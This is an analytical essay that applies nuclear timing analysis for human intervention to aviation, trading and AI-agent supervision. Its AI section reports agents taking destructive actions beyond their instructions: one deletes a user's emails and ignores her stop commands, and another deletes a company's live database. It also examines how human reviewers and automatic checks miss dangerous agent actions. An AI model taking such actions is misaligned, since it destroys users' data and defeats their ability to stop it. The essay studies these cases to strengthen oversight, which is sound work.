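Boeing put pilots in a simulator to judge how serious the hazard was. It moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that might cause the movement, so the tests left out the other effects of that reading.

In the accidents, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started around takeoff. The two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes, which triggered alerts. MCAS activated only after the crew had retracted the flaps, when the pilots were already dealing with several other warnings.

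The tests therefore provided weak evidence about how quickly pilots would recognize the problem. They left out alerts that the same fault would predictably trigger, much as a fire demonstration might leave out smoke and false alarms. The NTSB found that neither the tests nor Boeing's written safety assessment had examined how the combined alerts might affect a pilot's choice of procedure.

This gap mattered because Boeing's safety assessment relied on a prompt response from pilots to classify the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. If more realistic tests had shown slow or mistaken responses, Boeing might have had to design MCAS to stricter standards.

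#### What the crews faced

The crews had no single deadline that an analyst could compare with 4 seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer for about 10 seconds at a time. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS started again 5 seconds later. If the pilots had done nothing, the stabilizer would have stayed in its nose-down position for as long as the false reading lasted.

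MCAS pushed the nose of Lion Air 610 down more than 20 times in about the last 6 minutes, and the pilots responded quickly enough to counter it fully all but the last few times. They did not use the two cutout switches that would have disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor. They had enough time to move the switches, but amid the other alerts they did not identify the procedure that called for it. The nuclear crews that never started the positive displacement pump failed in a similar way.

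Boeing had also concluded that pilots would recognize "continuous" nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, the failure the procedure covers. But MCAS stopped whenever the pilots used their trim switches and started again later. Pilots probably find it harder to match this intermittent movement to a procedure for continuous movement.

The Ethiopian crew identified the cutout switches and discussed them after the second MCAS movement. The recorded data are consistent with the pilots moving the switches soon afterward. This stopped MCAS but did not undo the movement it had already made, so the pilots still had to pull on the column to keep the aircraft level. The data suggest that the switches were on again about 32 seconds before impact. The pilots made two brief trim inputs, and 5 seconds later MCAS acted again and the nose dropped. An analyst who counted the action as complete when the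 crew first moved the switches would have left out the work of bringing the aircraft back into balance.

A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight with the same fault. After several MCAS movements, the captain moved the switches to cutout. He tried them in the normal position, but the problem came back, so he returned them to cutout. The crew worked through three checklists, flew on with manual trim and landed safely.

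One of these three crews survived, so in the NRC's terms the response looks feasible but not reliable. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure probability, and the sensor error was much larger on the Ethiopian aircraft than on the Lion Air one. But they do show that one crew's success was no basis for expecting every crew to succeed.

#### The NTSB's recommendations

In September 2019, while the accident investigations were still under way, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to consider every alert that could accompany a failure wherever its 737 MAX safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also wanted Boeing to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently. The NTSB asked for the same from manufacturers of other large aircraft, and wanted the FAA to notify foreign regulators.

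Two recommendations addressed the assumption itself, calling on the FAA to develop methods for testing how pilots recognize and respond to failures, then require manufacturers to use those methods in certification. A joint FAA-industry study had already found in 2002 that existing ways of assessing human error were not "very satisfactory". The NTSB did not propose replacing 4 seconds with another number. A longer standard time would have been easier to enforce, but it could be wrong in the same way for the next system, because pilots' response depends on which alarms sound together.

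The last two recommendations called for diagnostic tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action, and for the FAA to require them in aircraft. The NTSB cited Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after a series of failure messages did not help the crew work out that the aircraft's speed probes were blocked. In the nuclear timeline, such tools would reduce cognition time. They could also prevent a wrong decision, which a longer time window would not necessarily do.

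### The five-second pause of May 2010

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US stock and futures prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, describes an automatic pause that came near the bottom of the fall.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company had started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' final report, quoted in Donald Marron's *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the company's algorithm was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them. That raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes,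 whereas the same company had once taken more than 5 hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a large order.

At 2:45:28 p.m., a safeguard on CME Group's exchange paused E-mini trading for 5 seconds. The exchange's computer pauses trading when the next trades would trigger a chain of automatic sell orders and push the price outside a set range, which was 6 points in either direction for the E-mini. When trading resumed, buyers were offering 1056.50, and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to CME Group.

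Nobody had to notice the cue or decide to stop trading. In 5 seconds, few people could check for bad news, judge whether the price was wrong and place an order. The pause mostly gave other computers time to send buy orders, so its success is not evidence that traders can respond within 5 seconds. The recovery right after the pause suggests that it helped, although one event cannot show how prices would have moved without it.

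People had longer to notice the selling that came before. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the final report, puts the algorithm's sales at about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. Selling that many at the pace of the company's earlier order would have taken more than 2 hours. Someone watching the order could have seen that it was unusually fast, but the algorithm had no price or time limit to slow it down, and it kept selling until 2:51, even as prices rose.

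The pause also applied only to the E-mini. The selling moved on to individual stocks, some of which briefly traded for a penny. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, describes how firms' trading systems paused and many firms stopped offering to trade. Orderly trading started to return at about 3 p.m., roughly 15 minutes after the E-mini pause, once people had checked their data. That interval is a rough estimate of how long people needed to assess the situation.

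FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of a committee advising the two regulators thought the 5-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news moved the market.

#### Current rules for halting trading

US markets now also have longer automatic pauses. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% triggers another 15-minute halt. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Exchanges halted the whole market four times in March 2020. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and their advisers, examines those halts.

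Each stock has a price band based on its average price over the previous 5 minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for 5 minutes. Traders took about 15 minutes to assess the situation in 2010, which is as long as the market halt but three times as long as the stock pause. The pause may still be long enough for them to decide the simpler question of whether an order was a mistake.

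EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026) reports that the New York Stock Exchange plans to add a trading session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. In August 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved temporary price bands for overnight trading. The exchanges expected the new hours and the bands to start on December 6, 2026, according to the LULD Plan, their joint agreement on price limits. Fewer people are likely to be watching at 3 a.m., so trading will depend more on automatic price limits.

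S&P 500 futures already trade through the night. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a 7% price limit in either direction between 5 p.m. and 8:30 a.m. Chicago time, and a 2-minute pause if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had missed one of Knight's eight order-routing servers when installing new code. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it.

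The old code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the old code. The server therefore kept sending orders for trades that Knight had already completed. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old code. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it could do harm. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read such messages when they arrived. Nobody acted on them, so on the nuclear timeline they did not end the delay.

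After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held unmatched trades. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which source these trades were coming from.

They then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that its technical staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". In one attempted fix, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers as well and made the problem worse.

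Knight took 45 minutes to stop the orders, but this was not a deadline after which stopping would have been useless. If the loss had grown evenly, each minute would have cost about $10 million, and stopping after 5 minutes would have saved around $400 million. Disconnecting a server is a short task, so staff with a rule for when to do it could probably have finished in far less than 45 minutes. However, nobody timed this, and the actual loss depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares.

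Speed matters much more if the goal is to keep the account within its $2 million limit. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If the positions had grown at an even rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. No trader watching a screen could have enforced that limit. It required a control that automatically blocked further orders, and Knight had not connected the limit to one.

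A US rule already required brokers to have controls to prevent orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight's case, settled for $12 million, was the first brought under that rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC also noted that a second person checking the installation could have found the missed server. That check would have happened before the market opened, when nobody was under time pressure.

### When more time would have helped

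A longer warning would help some of the slow drivers, because they have a clear cue and a simple first task. It would help less in the seconds after the handover. During the sudden fall in the E-mini, even a few extra minutes might have let traders check the news, but the exchange could only have provided those minutes by first stopping the market automatically.

More time would have helped Knight little without a rule for when to stop trading, and another 45 minutes of trading would have added to the loss. The Lion Air crew also had minutes rather than seconds, but its cues pointed to several problems at once. In both cases, an analyst who compared only the time available with the time required could have judged the action feasible. The feasibility checks on cues, procedures and training would have been more likely to expose the weakness.

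## People supervising fast AI systems

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending emails. It may act every few seconds, and some of its actions, such as deleting a database, can be hard or impossible to undo. The nuclear timeline can also describe the situation of the person who is supposed to stop the agent.

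| Nuclear timeline | Supervising an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Cue | An alert, a log entry or a request for approval |
| End of the system time window | The moment after which nobody can undo the harm |
| Cognition time | Noticing the cue, reading it and deciding whether to intervene |
| Execution time | Refusing the request, stopping the agent or restoring what it changed |

### Approving and monitoring

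If an AI agent has to wait for approval before deleting a file, a supervisor who takes an hour to answer delays the task by an hour, but the file is still there. If the agent acts first and a person monitors it, that person has to catch and undo any harm while it is still reversible. Suppose a deleted file stays recoverable for 10 minutes and the supervisor opens the log at minute 7. Three minutes are left, so a check and repair that take 4 minutes are not feasible.

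Approval therefore removes the risk of finishing too late, but people can still make the wrong decision. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an Anthropic article about its coding agent, reports an experiment on this. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and approve commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. In nuclear terms, this is a feasible action with a human error probability (HEP) of about 0.86. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

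The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Real users approve 97% of requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't show how often they overlook a dangerous one. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections may be about how to do the work rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional plan than to a stream of single commands.

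Users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips approval requests. An earlier study of the same agent, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.

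Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving to monitoring, and argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its figures fit such a shift, but they don't show that users who monitor the agent step in soon enough. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will often find the work already done.

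### How many actions people can review

The minimum number of reviewers is the number of actions per hour multiplied by the time each review takes, in hours. If agents take 600 actions an hour and each review takes one minute, every hour brings 600 minutes of work, which fully occupies ten reviewers. They have no time for breaks or for clearing a queue after a burst of actions.

With nine reviewers, the queue grows by 60 actions an hour. After eight hours, 480 actions are waiting, and a new one waits 53 minutes for review. If the agents need approval, they are idle for those 53 minutes. If people review the actions afterward, the wait counts as delay on the timeline. If each action can be reversed instantly, but only within 30 minutes, the reviewers start to miss that deadline after about 4 hours and 20 minutes, although each review still takes one minute. An analyst who timed one reviewer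 on one action would overlook the queue and judge the job feasible.

Reviewing only irreversible actions would greatly reduce the work. In a sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At 600 actions an hour, that is about five an hour, which one person could check in five minutes. However, a Claude model made this classification, and a screening system would have to make it before each action. If the system misclassified a permanent deletion as reversible, no reviewer would see the request.

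### More than 1,000 targets in a day

In the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System, military software that uses AI to help select targets and plan strikes. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), they struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds or less.

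Many people can review targets at the same time, so the figure of 86 seconds per target does not show that anyone approved a target that quickly. Ten reviewers working around the clock could have spent 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and a hundred could have spent 2.4 hours. It is unclear how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took. Reviewers may have checked some targets before the war began. They may also have spent time on targets they rejected, which the total leaves out.

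The first day's total was ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the US research institute CSIS. If the same number of fully occupied reviewers had handled ten times as many targets, each target would have received a tenth of the time. But if the software mainly saved time on finding targets and matching them with weapons, the time for checking each one may not have changed. After three weeks, the pace had slowed and settled at 300 to 500 targets a day (Al-Monitor, 2026), or one every three to five minutes.

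Former officials told O'Connor that the people behind such systems may be unable to keep up. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, cautions that misunderstandings about AI's part in the strikes obscure the deeper question of how much deliberation armed forces are giving up for speed. The strike totals make this a reasonable concern, but staffing records would be needed to show whether reviewers had enough time.

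One of the first day's strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, describes the basic problem as an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. A reviewer who compared the target with that record would have had no cue that anything was wrong, however long they spent on it. To catch the error, the time required would have needed to include time to find newer evidence, such as a recent image.

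David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then, so AI's role was still unresolved. Even if Petraeus is right, the person may not have had enough time or the right information to decide well.

### Agents that deleted data

Two incidents from 2026 have enough recorded clock times to reconstruct parts of their timelines. In February, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and told it not to act until she said so. Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation and describes her screenshots. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost her instruction in the process.

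At 6:00 p.m., when the agent was already deleting emails, Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she sent more messages telling it to stop, but it continued. She wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Yue noticed the problem and decided to intervene within two minutes of her first question. Execution failed because her messages did not stop the agent. An analyst who timed only her noticing and deciding could have judged the intervention feasible. The nuclear feasibility check on whether equipment works would have revealed the problem if someone had tried to stop the agent from a phone beforehand. Some of the harm may have been reversible, since email services usually keep deleted messages in a trash folder for a while.

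The second incident was much faster. On April 24, an agent was doing routine work for PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental businesses. The agent was supposed to be working in a test environment, but it ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, gives most of the times.

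| Time from the deletion | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before | Nobody received a warning or a request for approval |
| 9 seconds | The database was gone, and the backups stored with it appeared to be gone too |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane had contacted the head of Railway, the company that hosted the data |
| More than 30 hours | Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data |
| About 3 days | Railway told Crane that it had recovered the data |

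The last row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The window for preventing the deletion closed before anyone had a cue, so the time available was zero and the HEP was 1.0. The deletion turned out to be reversible for days, but Crane had no way of knowing that and had meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions sent by programs. Under that rule, Crane would have had more than 47 hours left when he contacted the company.

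A third case is less certain because it rests on a Reddit post that its author later deleted. According to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, a developer wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. If the files disappeared at an even rate, someone who stopped the agent after 20 seconds would still have lost about 9,400 of them. Even a late intervention would save some files in a case like this, so a single deadline describes it poorly.

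### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it safely.

The article sets no time limit and does not expressly require a timed trial. A regulator could argue that oversight is not effective if the stop always comes too late, but a provider could cite a working stop button as evidence of compliance without showing that anyone would press it in time. The NRC's 2007 criteria are stricter because they include a demonstration.

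The EU has also postponed these duties. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now August 2, 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, specifies that the new schedule covers the first three sections of the act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14.

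The stand-alone category covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that sorts someone's email or edits a small company's code probably falls outside it.

### How far the comparison holds

The basic feasibility rule can be applied to AI systems without using any nuclear data. If an agent can finish a permanent deletion in 9 seconds and the first alert comes afterward, no supervisor can prevent the deletion, however skilled. A company that relies on its supervisor to prevent it makes the same mistake as an analyst who assigns an HEP of 0.01 to operating a switch that nobody can reach.

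It is harder to estimate the probability that a feasible intervention will succeed. Engineers can simulate how long a reactor core will survive without cooling, but nobody can calculate in the same way how long a leaked password will stay harmless. In other cases, designers can set the time available themselves, for example with a 48-hour undo period, which is more certain than most time windows in a PRA.

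Nuclear operators also have procedures that list the cues for each action, whereas an agent with an open-ended task can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed. Automatic checks can produce alerts, but only for problems they can detect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that one such check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. If 17% is right, a supervisor who relies entirely on the alerts cannot have an HEP below 0.17 for such actions, even with unlimited time.

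Most people who supervise agents are not trained crews. Yue worked in AI safety, and her agent failed on her real inbox after working well on a small test inbox. The lack of data is easier to fix here than in the nuclear industry. The test with 1,053 people was far larger than the 65-crew test that EPRI and NRC use as an example, and a company can repeat such a test without shutting down a plant. But developers may replace the model behind an agent within months, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

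Agents also act far more often than reactors have accidents, so errors add up quickly. If 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous and agents take 600 actions an hour, a dangerous action occurs about every 17 hours. If reviewers miss the same share as the testers did, one gets past them about every 19 hours.

### Buying time

The available remedies affect different parts of the timeline, and each has a cost.

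| Remedy | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold before irreversible actions | The window stays open until someone answers | The agent waits, perhaps all night |
| Delayed deletion | People have longer to notice and undo a mistake | Storage, and data that someone wants gone stays longer |
| Rate limit | Less harm accumulates before someone responds | Legitimate bulk work slows down too |
| Automatic check | Nobody has to respond to the actions it blocks | It misses some dangerous actions and blocks some harmless ones |
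| Narrower permissions | The agent cannot start the harmful action | More setup, and fewer tasks the agent can do |
| Stopping when nobody answers | The outcome no longer depends on a quick response | Unfinished work |

A hold works best if it is rare. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though the testers missed most of the dangerous commands. This advice is consistent with that result if people read a few important requests more carefully than a long series of routine ones. But fewer requests alone may not be enough, since the refusal rate was 17% early in the session.

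Delayed deletion would have helped at PocketOS, but only because Crane noticed quickly. A company that did not check its database over a long weekend could miss a 48-hour window. A delay on deletions also cannot recall an email or a password that an agent has already sent. Abdelwahab says the general aim is to make destructive steps slow and recovery fast, and to keep the point of no return as far as possible from a single click.

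A rate limit helps only if the harm consists of many small steps. It would not have helped with the PocketOS agent, which needed only one deletion. With a limit of ten deletions a minute, losing 48,218 files would take about 80 hours, and a developer who noticed after five minutes would have lost 50. But a developer who wanted to delete all those files would also have to wait 80 hours.

Automatic checks have the best test results, although most of those results come from the company that makes the check. In the experiment with the dangerous commands, Anthropic found that its check would have blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The human testers refused only six that the check would have allowed. In the invented case of 600 actions an hour, the check alone would let a dangerous action through about every 6.3 days. Adding ten full-time reviewers who performed like the testers would extend that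 to about 6.7 days.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant requests for approval do not make people safe, but points to the 11% of commands that the check would have allowed. He also wants more independent confirmation of how well the check resists malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Like a fire barrier around a cable, this removes the need for anyone to respond in time. At PocketOS, the agent found an access token, or digital key, that someone had created for managing web addresses but that also allowed the agent to delete the database.

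A check that blocks too many harmless actions creates extra work for reviewers. The first stage of Anthropic's check, which is fast and cautious, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on the company's own staff. At 600 actions an hour, that would be 51 false alarms, enough to occupy one reviewer for most of the hour. A slower second stage reduced the rate to 0.4%, or two or three an hour, but let through more of the dangerous actions.

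Designers also have to decide what happens when nobody responds. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running where no user can answer, it ends the run. Stopping is a safe default only if the task can be safely interrupted at that point. Ending a coding task early may lose only a few hours of work, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable, and one that runs a cooling system could do more harm by stopping than by continuing.
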